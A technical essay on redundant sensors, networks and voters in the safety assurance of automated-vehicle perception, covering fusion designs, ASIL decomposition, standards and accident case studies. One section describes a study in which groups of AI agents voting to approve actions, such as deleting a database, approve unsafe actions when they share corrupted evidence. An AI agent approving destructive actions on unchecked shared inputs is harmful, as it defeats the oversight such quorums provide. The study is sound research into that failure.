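# Redundant Sensors, Representations and Models in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning

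## What redundancy means in a learned perception system

In safety engineering, redundancy means giving a system more than one way to do a task, so that the task still gets done when one way fails. Airliners carry several flight computers for this reason, and cars have two brake circuits. In an automated vehicle, much of the risk comes from perception, the step that turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the road and the people on it. Neural networks now do most of this work. A network learns its behaviour from examples, so nobody can check it line by line against a specification, and even a very good one will sometimes be wrong. Redundancy is attractive because it lets the system tolerate errors in individual networks, as long as the networks are not all wrong at once.

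A vehicle might detect pedestrians with two networks, one fed by a camera and the other by a lidar and a radar together. Each path from sensor to prediction is a channel. Mobileye's product page *True Redundancy* describes a real example. The company built one development vehicle that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone, and it combines the two systems for production. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020) argues for the same split, but Weast worked at Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, so his support is not independent.

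### What a miss and a ghost cost

A channel can miss a pedestrian who is there or report one who is not, which engineers call a ghost. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which sets out the theory behind the Mobileye design, defines both errors by their effect on driving. A miss is safety-critical when the sensing system treats a dangerous situation as safe, and a ghost is safety-critical when the system treats a safe situation as dangerous. Weast likewise considers it unimportant if a system overlooks an object 50 metres off the side of the road, because the vehicle would have driven the same way had the system noticed it.

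After a miss, the vehicle has no signal to brake. How much harm a ghost does depends on speed and traffic. *On a Formal Model* counts ghosts as dangerous when the vehicle is going fast, brakes hard for no reason and has a car behind it. Weast expects an uncomfortable ride but no crash, so long as other drivers keep a safe distance. However, he later writes that human drivers often follow too closely to be sure of stopping, which undercuts that condition. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assured its first system that lets the driver look away from the road. It gives each error its own top-level safety requirement, one to avoid collisions and one to avoid unnecessary braking above comfort level. That seems the better treatment on a motorway, though a ghost does very little harm at walking pace in a car park.

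### Three places for redundancy, six designs

In most perception networks, an encoder turns the raw input into a latent representation, a vector of numbers that summarises the scene in a form learned during training. Later layers turn that vector into a prediction, such as a box around a pedestrian. Redundancy can therefore exist in the data sources (two sensors cover the same crossing), the latent representations (two encodings each carry enough information to find the pedestrian) or the models (two networks each make a prediction).

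*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) lists six ways to arrange sensors and networks. It uses "committee" to mean a group of networks that do the same job.

| Design | Several sensors | Several networks | What a tester can examine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One sensor, one network | no | no | only the whole |
| 2. One sensor, a committee | no | yes | each network, always on the same sensor's data |
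| 3. All sensors, one fusing network | yes | no | only the whole |
| 4. All sensors, a committee of fusing networks | yes | yes | each network, always on the full set of sensors |
| 5. One network per sensor, results fused afterwards | yes | yes | each sensor with its network |
| 6. One committee per sensor, results fused afterwards | yes | yes | each sensor with its committee, and each network in it |

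Every design except the first contains some redundancy, but Gottschalk and colleagues restrict both design 1 and design 3 to direct testing of the whole system. Design 3 is easy to misjudge because it may have a camera, a lidar and a radar with overlapping views, and may even keep working after losing one. But it produces only one prediction, so there are no separate error counts to collect and multiply.

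Designs 2 and 4 offer separate counts, one per network. But a single dirty lens spoils the input of every network in design 2, and in design 4 it does so to the extent that the networks rely on that camera. Design 5 is close to the vehicle with two channels, except that this vehicle groups lidar and radar together. If both feed a single network, that channel is a design 3 inside a design 5, so a tester can separate it from the camera but cannot separate the lidar from the radar. Mobileye also describes something nearer to design 6, with different algorithms inside one channel: its camera channel finds vehicles both by recognising their appearance in a single image and by triangulating between several cameras.

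### Where the data merge

These designs differ mainly in when they combine the sensors. Early fusion combines raw data, feature-level fusion combines latent representations, and late fusion combines finished predictions. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) includes examples of the first two in its survey of earlier work. Older methods such as PointPainting merge camera and lidar data at single points or voxels (small cubes of space). TransFuser, a driving network, keeps one encoder for each sensor and links the two encoders by attention.

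Attention is a learned operation that mixes vectors using weights it computes from the vectors themselves. It can, in principle, give a low weight to a camera vector affected by glare. *MOJITO* (2026), another driving network, cuts the camera image and the lidar scan into pieces and represents each piece as a vector of 384 numbers. It joins these with further vectors for the driving action and passes the whole sequence through one shared attention layer. Each output vector can contain information from every input vector, so after this layer there is no camera-only path to test.

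A diagram does not always show reliably where a system first combines data from different sensors. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate encoder for each type of sensor, with attention joining the results in a shared latent space, and compares the separation of the encoders to the independence that safety standards require of redundant subsystems. But the implementation it describes uses early fusion. It projects the lidar points onto the camera's image plane, fills in the gaps, aligns the result with the camera picture and passes the fused data to a single Vision Transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches). To tell which design a system uses, an assessor should look for the first step at which one sensor's data can alter another's.

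Late fusion keeps the channels separate the longest. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), several perception models each produce a list of objects, with each object's class, position and orientation, before the lists are compared.

### Able to do the task alone

Mobileye distinguishes redundant sensors from complementary ones, which each supply certain elements of the scene for a single combined model. The practical test for redundancy is whether one channel can still do the job when the other is removed. Complementary sensors fail this test because removing one leaves the model without the elements it supplied, so several sensors pointing at the same road are not necessarily redundant.

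Weast applies this test to the usual arrangement, in which camera, radar and lidar feed one combined channel. He asks whether the channel could still interpret the scene if there were mud on the front camera, or if large metal plates on the road confused the radar, and answers "likely not", since it was designed to rely on all three sensors. He calls such a system redundant, because the fields of view overlap, but not independent. On the stricter meaning used here, overlap does not make the system redundant until somebody shows that the remaining sensors suffice. The proposal by Kirchner and colleagues has the same condition, since it keeps working after losing a sensor provided that the others carry enough information for the task. Most of the safety claim depends on that condition, which they leave to future work to validate.

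Whether two channels are redundant also depends on the task. A camera and a lidar-radar unit may each be able to find a pedestrian, but neither lidar nor radar measures colour, so for reading a traffic light they are complementary at best. Mobileye states that it assigns both channels to sense all elements of the environment, but it is hard to see how the lidar-radar channel could identify a red light without help from a camera. Redundancy also depends on conditions. If the camera channel cannot find a pedestrian in dark clothing on an unlit road, the vehicle has only the lidar-radar channel to detect that pedestrian.

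### Copies, and channels that differ

Two channels can each pass the test and still fail together, most obviously when they are identical. *Homogeneous Redundancy*, an entry in the design pattern catalogue of the Australian research agency CSIRO, recommends running identical AI components and accepting a result only when they agree. It lists the two AI chips in each Tesla computer as a known use, and extra running costs and slower execution as drawbacks. CSIRO offers the pattern as a remedy both for faulty or malicious hardware and for highly uncertain AI components.

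The hardware half of that claim is sound, but the other half is doubtful for neural networks. In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, Doran and Reif (2020) showed a trained network the same image of a handwritten digit 10,000 times and got the same output every time. If one such network misclassifies an image, an identical copy will give the same wrong answer, and a consensus check will not catch the error. Doran and Reif did not test an identical pair because they expected it to reveal only random errors, such as a bit flipped by radiation.

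Doran and Reif tested two networks with different architectures. The fully connected network got 1.60% of the test digits wrong, and the convolutional network got 0.42% wrong. The two agreed on a wrong digit in 0.19% of cases and disagreed in 1.58%. Comparing their outputs therefore caught more than half of the convolutional network's errors, but it left a much larger number of cases undecided. A digit reader can set those cases aside for a human, while a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h has to respond to each one. Doran and Reif report limited success, and recognising digits is very different from detecting pedestrians.

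Redundant components can differ in more than their architecture. Cheng, Gulati and Yan (2019), in *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, reserve the term "diverse redundancy" for using different paradigms or algorithms across the whole workflow from sensing to actuation. *Connected Dependability Cage* backs up its several AI models with a fallback path that uses no AI. None of the six designs includes such a path.

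How much diversity a vehicle needs depends on which failures its designers want to guard against. A camera can break, for example through a loose connector, or it can work as built and deliver a correct picture of a pedestrian against a low sun, whom the network may still miss. Of the two main road-vehicle standards, ISO 26262 covers faults in hardware and software, while ISO 21448 covers the second kind of failure, which it calls functional insufficiencies. Werling and colleagues give the example of a requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres, with a distance error of at most 1 metre. No current perception system meets this requirement every time, and fixing individual bugs will not change that. They also point out that a flipped bit and a misclassified object can both cause false braking, so the vehicle may behave identically in both cases. The distinction still matters for redundancy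 because it determines what the second channel must be. An identical spare can take over from a broken unit, but it does not help with the low sun and repeats any mistake that both copies learned in training.

### Rules for combining channels

Late fusion needs a rule for when the channels disagree. The common choice is a k-out-of-n rule, which reports a pedestrian when at least k of the n channels do. Automotive papers write this as "MooN", so 2oo3 means two out of three. *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems* (2022) applies the notation both to sensors and to the microcontrollers behind them, so "2oo3" can mean two of three sensors or two of three microcontrollers.

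If each channel misses a pedestrian with probability $p$, and the misses are independent, the rule detects that pedestrian with probability

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}(1-p)^{j}\,p^{\,n-j}.$$

Lowering k makes misses rarer and ghosts more common. To see by how much, suppose that each channel misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and reports a ghost in one empty scene in 1,000, independently of the other channels.

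| Rule | Misses | Ghosts |
|---|---|---|
| 1-out-of-2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 2 in 1,000 |
| 2-out-of-2 | about 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 2-out-of-3 | about 3 in 1,000,000 | about 3 in 1,000,000 |

Three channels can reduce both misses and ghosts, which is why *On a Formal Model* analyses a majority of three. A vehicle with two channels has to choose which error to reduce. Mobileye states that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two channels' probabilities. That is correct only if the channels' misses are independent and the vehicle acts whenever either channel reports something, which means it also acts on the ghosts from both.

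Fog is a fair test of that assumption because it affects both camera and lidar. *On a Formal Model* argues that it affects them differently: the camera tends to miss objects, while the lidar tends to detect objects that aren't there, because its light reflects off particles in the air. If so, a 2-out-of-2 rule would fail to brake for a pedestrian the camera missed, while a 1-out-of-2 rule would brake for her but also for many false detections. The paper argues that these false stops would do little harm, because the lidar's warnings would already have slowed the vehicle to a low speed. This account is plausible, but a safety case would need measurements from fog to support it.

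Redundancy done well can greatly reduce the work needed to assure safety. Werling and colleagues give an example of a 2-out-of-3 vote among camera, lidar and radar, in which 1,000 recorded pedestrian encounters support a failure estimate that would otherwise take about 100,000 faultless stops. Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy* claims that redundancy cuts the validation data needed from millions of hours to tens of thousands, although the company's product page puts the larger figure at hundreds of millions. ISO 26262 also allows developers to build each of two sufficiently independent elements to a lower integrity level, a procedure called ASIL decomposition. But these reductions all depend on each channel being able to find pedestrians without the other, and on the two not missing the same people. Neither claim is needed for a vehicle with a single channel. Gottschalk and colleagues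 calculate that showing that the errors of two channels are sufficiently uncorrelated can take about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

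## Stating what the redundancy has to prove

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An assessor can check a claim in that argument only if it names the task and the conditions, and preferably it should also give a number. For instance, a developer might claim that in at least 999 of 1,000 encounters on lit roads at up to 50 km/h, the camera channel alone detects a pedestrian in the vehicle's path early enough for the vehicle to stop. "We have redundant sensors" is too weak a claim, because it would be true even if the vehicle's software ignored one of the sensors.

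### Five claims and what would defeat them

For the vehicle with a camera channel and a lidar-radar channel, the general statement breaks down into five claims. Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a finding that would overturn a claim, and it helps to write the defeaters down before testing starts.

| Claim | Evidence wanted | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Each channel is good enough alone | Misses and ghosts of each channel with the other switched off, counted separately for night, rain and glare | A condition within the intended use in which a channel falls short of its own requirement |
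| The channels rarely fail together | A count of pedestrians that both channels missed, and a list of causes that could affect both | A shared cause with no countermeasure, or more joint misses than the safety calculation assumed |
| The fusion step keeps a correct channel's contribution | Recorded cases in which only one channel was right, with the fused output for each | Pedestrians that one channel found and the fused output left out |
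| The vehicle notices the loss of a channel and survives it | Tests with a channel disabled or degraded on purpose, including how long the vehicle takes to react | A dormant fault, meaning a channel that has failed unnoticed while the other covers for it |
| All this stays true after updates | The same tests, repeated on each new release | A retrained network that ships with its predecessor's test results |

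"Good enough alone" contains two requirements, and the safety case needs a figure for each. While both channels work, each may fall short of the target for the whole vehicle, since otherwise the second would be unnecessary. Once one channel has failed, the other has to do the task alone, perhaps at a lower speed and only until the vehicle has stopped somewhere safe.

"Rarely" also has to be replaced with a number, because both channels will sometimes miss the same pedestrian. The fusion claim is stricter if the vehicle brakes whenever either channel reports a pedestrian. A voter that follows this rule should never drop a detection, so a single dropped detection reveals a bug. A learned fusion network will occasionally drop one, so the claim about it has to state a permitted rate.

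In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) considered a similar case, freight trains that run without staff. They concluded from the performance data then available that a single learned channel could not meet the hazard rate for SIL-3, the second-highest rail integrity level, and proposed two channels with a voter. If both channels see an obstacle but disagree about its distance, the voter takes the shorter one. If the disagreement persists, it reports a perception error, which can reveal a failed channel. They would either build one channel from conventional image processing without AI or train two networks differently, and in both cases test statistically whether the channels are independent.

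### From a crash rate to a requirement on a channel

The permitted rates have to come from the safety target for the whole vehicle. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, observed that safety cases for automated driving usually omit this step. They make a top-level claim about crashes per million miles and a low-level claim about the share of traffic lights a detector recognises, but don't show how the detector's performance affects the crash rate. The paper's template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), uses arithmetic to connect the two claims.

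ISCaP starts from an upper bound on the probability that a perception error causes a crash, and divides that bound among hazardous situations like a budget. Within each situation, the probability is a product of three factors:

$$P(\text{situation})\times P(\text{dangerous errors}\mid\text{situation})\times P(\text{crash}\mid\text{situation, dangerous errors}).$$

Only the middle factor depends much on the detector. ISCaP splits this factor further by conditions that affect perception but not driving, such as lighting. It then converts the factor from sequences of frames to single frames, which a tester can count.

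Salay and colleagues did this analysis for PointPillars, a lidar-based object detector, in a vehicle approaching a stopped car at 40 km/h. They used physics and simulation to find that at the worst moment, 19.65 metres from the car, a 0.48-second interruption in braking is enough to cause a crash. That is 5 frames at 10 frames per second. But the vehicle has a tracker, which keeps track of the car until the detector has missed it in 9 consecutive frames. A crash therefore requires the detector to miss the car in at least 14 frames, out of at most 55 during the approach.

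On KITTI, a public set of driving recordings from around Karlsruhe, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 frames from ordinary scenes and in 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded ones. To allow for sampling error at 99% confidence, they raised these rates to 6.7% and 11.0%. If $p$ is the rate for one frame, and misses in different frames are independent, the probability of a dangerous sequence is at most

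$$\sum_{l=14}^{55}\binom{55}{l}\,p^{\,l}(1-p)^{55-l}.$$

This gives an upper bound of about 1 crash in 87,000 approaches in ordinary scenes and 1 in 490 in crowded ones. Weighted by how often each kind of scene occurs, the bound is about 1 in 10,000. The case study assumes that intersections are 500 metres apart and that each has a stopped car, so this bound would allow a crash every 5,000 km. That is too frequent to justify releasing a vehicle, but the figure is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes a stopped car at every intersection and counts every sequence with 14 misses as a crash.

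Crowded scenes make up 3.5% of the recordings but account for almost 90% of the bound because the sample is so small. The detector actually missed slightly fewer cars in them. With the measured 4.5% in place of 11.0%, the same formula gives about 1 in 10 million. A few thousand more crowded frames might improve this safety case more than a better detector would.

The weakest step is the assumption that the detector's misses are independent between frames. Salay and colleagues accept that this fails for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. If one stopped car in 1,000 is of a kind the detector never recognises, those cars alone would produce a dangerous sequence in 1 approach in 1,000, ten times the whole bound.

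For the vehicle that detects pedestrians and brakes on either channel's report, the method gives a limit on how often both channels may lose the same pedestrian for a dangerous number of frames. Setting a limit for the camera alone requires knowing how often the lidar-radar channel also misses pedestrians that the camera misses. The requirement should count encounters with pedestrians, since frame counts can mislead. The tracker can bridge the gaps if both channels drop single frames at random, but not if neither recognises a person in a wheelchair for five seconds.

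### ASIL decomposition, step by step

ISCaP determines how well a channel must perform, and ISO 26262 governs how rigorously developers must build it. A hazard analysis gives each safety goal an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the most demanding. A rating of QM ("quality management") means that ordinary good development practice is enough. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that each requirement derived from a safety goal inherits the goal's level, or the highest level if it serves several goals. ASIL decomposition is the permitted way to lower a requirement's level.

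The steps below follow the 2011 edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9*. A new safety case should cite the wording of the current 2018 edition, which keeps decomposition in clause 5 and adds an annex of example architectures and another on identifying dependent failures.

1. Take one safety requirement at a time. Detecting pedestrians and not braking for ghosts need separate decompositions.
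2. Write a requirement for each redundant element that fulfils the original requirement by itself. A camera that finds pedestrians by day and a lidar that finds them by night do not qualify.
3. Assign these requirements to sufficiently independent elements. Without that independence, the elements keep the original level. Two copies of one device or program are generally not independent enough.
4. Choose a permitted split. An ASIL D requirement can become C and A, B and B, or D and QM. Developers may choose higher levels than these, and may split a result again.
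5. Write the level of the safety goal in brackets, so that B(D) means an ASIL B requirement that came from an ASIL D goal.
6. Leave the targets for random hardware failures where they were.
7. If switching an element off would not prevent the hazard, show that the independent elements will be available when the vehicle needs them.

Developers often misunderstand the rule about hardware. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), written by people who helped develop the standard, says that the method addresses systematic failures, meaning mistakes in design or development, and that industry has not always applied it as intended. The consultancy FS Micro gives the example of a microcontroller rated QM(D) after decomposition. It has no remaining safety requirements for systematic failures, but it must still meet the ASIL D target for random hardware failures.

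The rule about availability matters more for automated vehicles than for most cars. *On the Application of ISO 26262* points out a tacit assumption in the standard, that a vehicle becomes safe once it switches off a faulty function. That holds for a failed parking assistant, because the driver can take over, but a driverless vehicle must still detect pedestrians while it pulls over.

ISO adds that decomposition does not in general apply to elements that select or switch between channels. A comparator or voter therefore stays at ASIL D even if the channels drop to ASIL B. This makes sense because a broken voter can discard two correct answers.

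### The same vehicle with a voter and with learned fusion

Suppose the hazard analysis assigns ASIL D to the requirement that the vehicle detect any pedestrian in its path in time to stop. The developers want to split this requirement into two, each rated ASIL B.

| Element | With a voter | With a learned fusion network |
|---|---|---|
| Camera channel | ASIL B(D) | ASIL D, since it cannot detect anyone without the fusion network |
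| Lidar-radar channel | ASIL B(D) | ASIL D, for the same reason |
| Combining element | ASIL D, a short program | ASIL D, a neural network |
| Random hardware failures | ASIL D targets | ASIL D targets |

With a voter, each channel produces its own list of pedestrians, and the vehicle brakes if either list contains someone in its path. Each channel can fulfil the requirement by itself, so the split is allowed if the analysis of shared causes finds no serious dependence. The voter needs some code to match objects and check for late messages, but engineers can specify all of it, review it line by line and test it thoroughly, which makes ASIL D manageable.

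The split doesn't help with ghosts when either channel can trigger the brakes, because neither channel alone can guarantee that the vehicle won't brake for nothing. The channels are therefore not redundant for that requirement, and both inherit its full ASIL. If the hazard analysis rates unnecessary hard braking at ASIL B, this adds no work, because the developers are already building both channels to B. If the rating is C, most of the work saved by the split is lost. If a voter triggers the brakes only when both channels call for it, the channels are redundant against ghosts but no longer against misses.

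If nobody knows how to certify the camera network, developers could use the split into D and QM, building the lidar-radar channel to ASIL D and leaving the camera at QM. The lidar-radar channel would then have to satisfy the whole requirement at the highest level, and the camera would add very little to the argument. Even at QM for this requirement, a camera that can trigger the brakes would need whatever level applies to false braking.

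The procedure fails for a learned fusion network because each element must meet the requirement by itself, and the camera encoder cannot. It outputs a latent representation, which contains no detections until the fusion network has processed it. The developers could give each encoder its own detection layers, and each would then pass a bench test. In the vehicle, however, the braking decision would still go through the fusion network, which can give a correct channel so little weight that the pedestrian is missing from the output. The network would then effectively be selecting between channels. Even if the developers dispute that this counts as channel selection, the channels are not independent, because both depend on the same network.

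The developers still have a large neural network that must meet ASIL D, which they hoped to avoid. It is unclear how they would meet that requirement, because ISO 26262 implicitly assumes that developers can specify all functionality, while *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports the view that developers can fully specify a perception system only by defining its training set.

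One solution is to send each channel's own detections to a simple voter that bypasses the fusion network and can brake the vehicle. The vehicle can still use the fused output to plan a smoother drive, as long as the fusion network cannot cancel the voter's command. The vehicle will brake more often for objects that aren't there, because the fusion network no longer helps the voter rule out false detections. Developers should settle this design before they train anything. *A Method towards the Systematic Architecting of Functionally Safe Automated Driving* (2019) likewise recommends decomposing as early as possible, preferably in the functional safety concept, where engineers first assign safety requirements to parts of the system.

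### Integrity levels are not error rates

B and B can together satisfy D, but the same arithmetic does not apply to the networks' error rates. An ASIL describes how much care developers must take to avoid and control faults, and ISO explicitly excludes nominal performance from the scope of the standard. If a fault-free camera network misses one pedestrian in 50 in heavy rain, a higher ASIL would not necessarily change that rate.

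A valid decomposition therefore does not justify multiplying one channel's miss rate by the other's. The "sufficient independence" of ISO 26262 does not show that their misses are independent, because the analysis behind it looks for causes, such as a shared power supply, and does not measure how often the errors of working networks coincide. The statistical test that Gleirscher and colleagues call for would measure this. A safety case for learned channels needs both the test and the analysis of causes, since a shared power supply that never failed during the test would not show up in the data.

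### What the other standards ask

The current edition of ISO 21448, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers misses by networks that work as trained and gaps in the specification. If fog hides a pedestrian from both channels, the developers must address this under ISO 21448, even if the ASIL decomposition was done well. The claims about each channel's performance on its own, joint misses and learned fusion therefore rest mainly on evidence gathered for this standard.

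The third document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals specifically with AI in road vehicles and the risk from insufficient outputs. Redundancy would fit in clause 10, which the contents list of a late draft assigns to the selection of AI technologies and to architectural and development measures, with examples. ISO/PAS 8800 is a Publicly Available Specification, which has a lower status than a full International Standard.

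All three are due to change. The revision of ISO 21448 began in October 2025, according to DIN's *Road vehicles* (2025), a project page of the German standards body, and had reached the working-draft stage by July 2026, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026). ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026. In the third edition of ISO 26262, Part 9 is a working draft, while ISO has already sent its member bodies a draft standard of the software part, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6*. HORIBA MIRA's *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2024) gave the end of 2027 as the publication date, subject to change. UL's *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the new edition would adapt Part 6 to machine learning. That could settle what ASIL B means for a neural network, which developers currently have to argue for themselves.

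UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, requires a safety case but does not prescribe a design. It has no table of permitted splits, so a developer who relies on redundancy has to argue for it directly.

Aviation has a close counterpart to ASIL decomposition. Under the SAE guideline ARP4754, two independent functions at development assurance level B can cover a catastrophic failure that would otherwise require level A. For learned components, the European regulator EASA has published separate guidance based on "learning assurance", under which developers provide evidence about the training data, the training process and how well the model generalises. Aviation therefore also assesses how rigorously developers built the redundant functions separately from how well the trained model performs.

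The AMLAS method, from the University of York, covers the safety case for a single learned component. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, divide the work into six stages:

1. define the component's role in the system and its environment;
2. turn the system's safety requirements into requirements on the learned component;
3. justify the data;
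4. justify the training;
5. verify the model on inputs it has not seen;
6. show that it still meets the system's requirements once deployed.

The stages run alongside development and repeat when a later stage reveals a problem, which suits a component that developers will retrain. ISCaP could supply the calculation for the second stage. Kirchner and colleagues also mention earlier work on checking the independence and diversity of redundant subsystems at runtime, so that engineers can add new components safely.

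The developers of the pedestrian-detecting vehicle could complete AMLAS once for each channel's network. That would give good support for the claim that each channel is good enough alone, and some support for the claim about updates. It would not show whether the channels fail together, because each safety case covers only one component. The two cases might also rely on the same recordings, labelled by the same people, in which case a pedestrian the labellers overlooked would be missing from the evidence for both.

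## Finding the causes that redundant channels share

A label that marks a pedestrian as background is a common cause because it can lead to errors in both channels at once. ISO 26262 classes both common-cause failures and cascading failures, in which a fault spreads from one channel to the other, as dependent failures. A short circuit in the lidar that pulls down the camera's power supply would be a cascading failure. In a dependent-failure analysis, analysts look for both kinds in drawings, parts lists, maintenance procedures and development records.

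Finding the causes that redundant channels share takes more than a list of parts. In three well-documented accidents, engineers had duplicated the critical equipment, but the shared cause was a specification in one, a cleaning job in another and the surrounding air in the third.

### Three accidents with duplicated equipment

The first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501 in June 1996, had two inertial reference units to measure its orientation and movement, one active and one on standby. They had identical hardware and software. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) describes how each unit tried to convert a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which has a maximum of 32,767. The number was too large, so the standby unit shut down, and the active unit did the same one 72-millisecond cycle later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the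 main computer treated as flight data, and the rocket swerved and broke up about 40 seconds into the flight.

The two units also shared a specification. The faulty conversion was in a function that engineers had carried over from Ariane 4 and that served no purpose after lift-off. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, but the project partners had agreed to leave its trajectory out of the units' specification. A second team working from the same specification might have written different code, but it would have had no more reason to expect the larger value. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board also criticised a culture of designing only for random hardware failures. The units were designed to shut down on any software exception and let a backup take over, so the same design error shut down both units even though their hardware was working.

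A ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the error, but the full flight simulations used software models in place of both units. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* therefore recommends complete tests with as much real equipment as feasible, and that no sensor stop sending its best-effort data. The second recommendation needs some care in a vehicle, because a poor estimate that looks like a normal measurement can do more harm than no data. The estimate should carry a flag so that the receiving software does not rely on it fully.

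The second case is XL Airways Germany flight 888T, an Airbus A320 that crashed off Perpignan in November 2008. Its three angle-of-attack sensors, which use vanes to measure the angle at which air meets the aircraft, each served a separate air data system. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, workers had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier, probably without masking the sensors properly. Water entered at least two of the sensors and froze in flight, because the aircraft heats the vanes but not the inside of the sensor bodies. *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, from the French accident investigators (BEA), confirms that sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving in level flight and did not move again.

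Two of the three sensors stuck at about 4 degrees, a normal angle for cruising. The monitoring system gave no warning of the blockage, according to the BEA's findings, which Albright (2016) reproduces on his aviation website. The frozen sensors also disabled the automatic protection against stalling. The crew slowed the aircraft at low altitude to check that protection, and lost control when it did not activate. The third sensor still worked and triggered the stall warning. All seven people on board died. The aircraft had three sensors and three data paths, but the sensors shared a design and had been through the same careless rinse.

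In a later incident, described in Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*, two stuck sensors outvoted a correct one. They reported 4.5 degrees, above the 4.2-degree limit for activating the protection, so the flight computer pushed the nose down unnecessarily. It disregarded the correct sensor because its designers had programmed it to accept two similar values. In the terms used for pedestrian detection, frozen sensors caused a miss on the A320 and a ghost on the A321. A US Department of Transportation rule for aircraft of this family requires replacement flight-control computers that better detect blocked sensors, including several blocked at once.

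Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 lost over the Atlantic in June 2009, had three pitot probes, which measure airspeed from air pressure. Each probe had its own air data computer and heating controller, and investigators found no fault in the controllers. But all three probes flew through the same ice crystals, and such conditions can exceed those the probes are qualified for. According to BEA's *Final Report* (2012), the accident began when the probes became obstructed and the measured speeds became inconsistent. The autopilot then disconnected, and the flight controls reverted to a mode with fewer protections.

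Here the computers detected the disagreement between channels, unlike on flight 888T, but they could not determine which speed was right, so the pilots had to deal with the problem. Ice was not the only cause of the crash, which killed 228 people. The BEA also lists the crew's control inputs and their failure to connect the lost airspeed with the right procedure. A driverless vehicle has no crew to take over, so its designers have to decide beforehand what it should do when the channels disagree and neither is known to be right.

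### Agents that read the same evidence

Language models that vote on a decision can fail in the same way. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) analyses groups of AI agents that must approve an action before a computer system carries it out. Suppose the action is to delete a copy of a database, and a stale monitoring feed wrongly shows that nobody is using the copy. Five agents vote separately, and three approvals are enough to go ahead. If three of the agents read that feed, its one error can produce all three approvals.

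He and Yu measure this by finding the smallest number of root faults that can affect enough voters to decide the outcome. That number is one in this example, despite the five voters. It is also one for a 2-out-of-3 vote among angle-of-attack sensors if a single rinse can block two of them. They prove that adding voters without raising the number of approvals required can never increase it.

A majority vote can even make things worse. In their calculation, an agent that reads the corrupted data wrongly approves with probability 0.94. If all the agents read those data and otherwise err independently, two out of three wrongly approve with probability

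$$3(0.94)^2(0.06)+(0.94)^3\approx 0.990.$$

With a 4-out-of-7 rule, the figure rises to 0.9996. The vote suppresses errors that only a few members make but reinforces an error that most make.

He and Yu also simulated groups of three agents that decided by majority vote. When all three agents received the same corrupted evidence, they approved 97.3% of unsafe actions. Using a different model for each agent lowered this only to 96.8%, whereas giving three copies of one model separate evidence lowered it to 6.7%. The simulation used no language models. He and Yu programmed how often corrupted evidence would mislead each agent, so the results mainly check that the simulation matches the arithmetic. They also left out faults common to a whole model family, which favours the group that uses one model. They have prepared 120 tasks that others can use to test real models.

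For a vehicle, the count is useful for screening but does not give a probability. A rare power failure and low winter sun can each affect both channels, and each cause gets a count of one, even though the sun may affect them every clear morning in December.

### From the scene to the output, and back to the specification

A trained network depends on physical parts while the vehicle drives and on everything that shaped it during development, so the analysis has to trace both kinds of dependency for each channel.

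1. State the failure precisely, for instance that both channels miss the same pedestrian for long enough to cause a crash. Do a separate analysis for ghosts.
2. Trace the operating path from the scene through the lens, sensor, cables, computer and network to the braking command. Include anyone who washes, repairs or calibrates the equipment.
3. Trace the development path through the specification, recordings, labels, starting weights, training code and test set.
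4. Identify each element exactly, by serial number, software version or dataset version. "Calibration" is too vague to compare between channels.
5. Ask what each element itself depends on, and keep going until the paths meet or reach the agreed boundary of the analysis. He and Yu give the example of two agents that use separate interfaces. They look independent until somebody notices that both interfaces query one database.
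6. Mark everything that lies on both paths. If nobody knows whether a link is shared, treat it as shared, as He and Yu recommend.
7. Write down how each marked item could make both channels fail, and assign a test or a design change to it.
8. Repeat the analysis when a network is retrained or a supplier changes a part.

Suppose the example vehicle's camera and lidar share a roof housing, its radar sits behind the front bumper, and one company trained both networks on recordings from one fleet. The table lists what the analysis might find.

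| Shared item | How both channels could miss the same pedestrian | Test or design change |
|---|---|---|
| Weather and scene | A parked van hides a child from every sensor | Stage hidden pedestrians and measured fog; lower the speed where the view is blocked |
| Mounting and lens | Mud or ice covers the roof housing, and radar alone is not enough | Soil the housing on purpose; move one sensor and give each its own washer |
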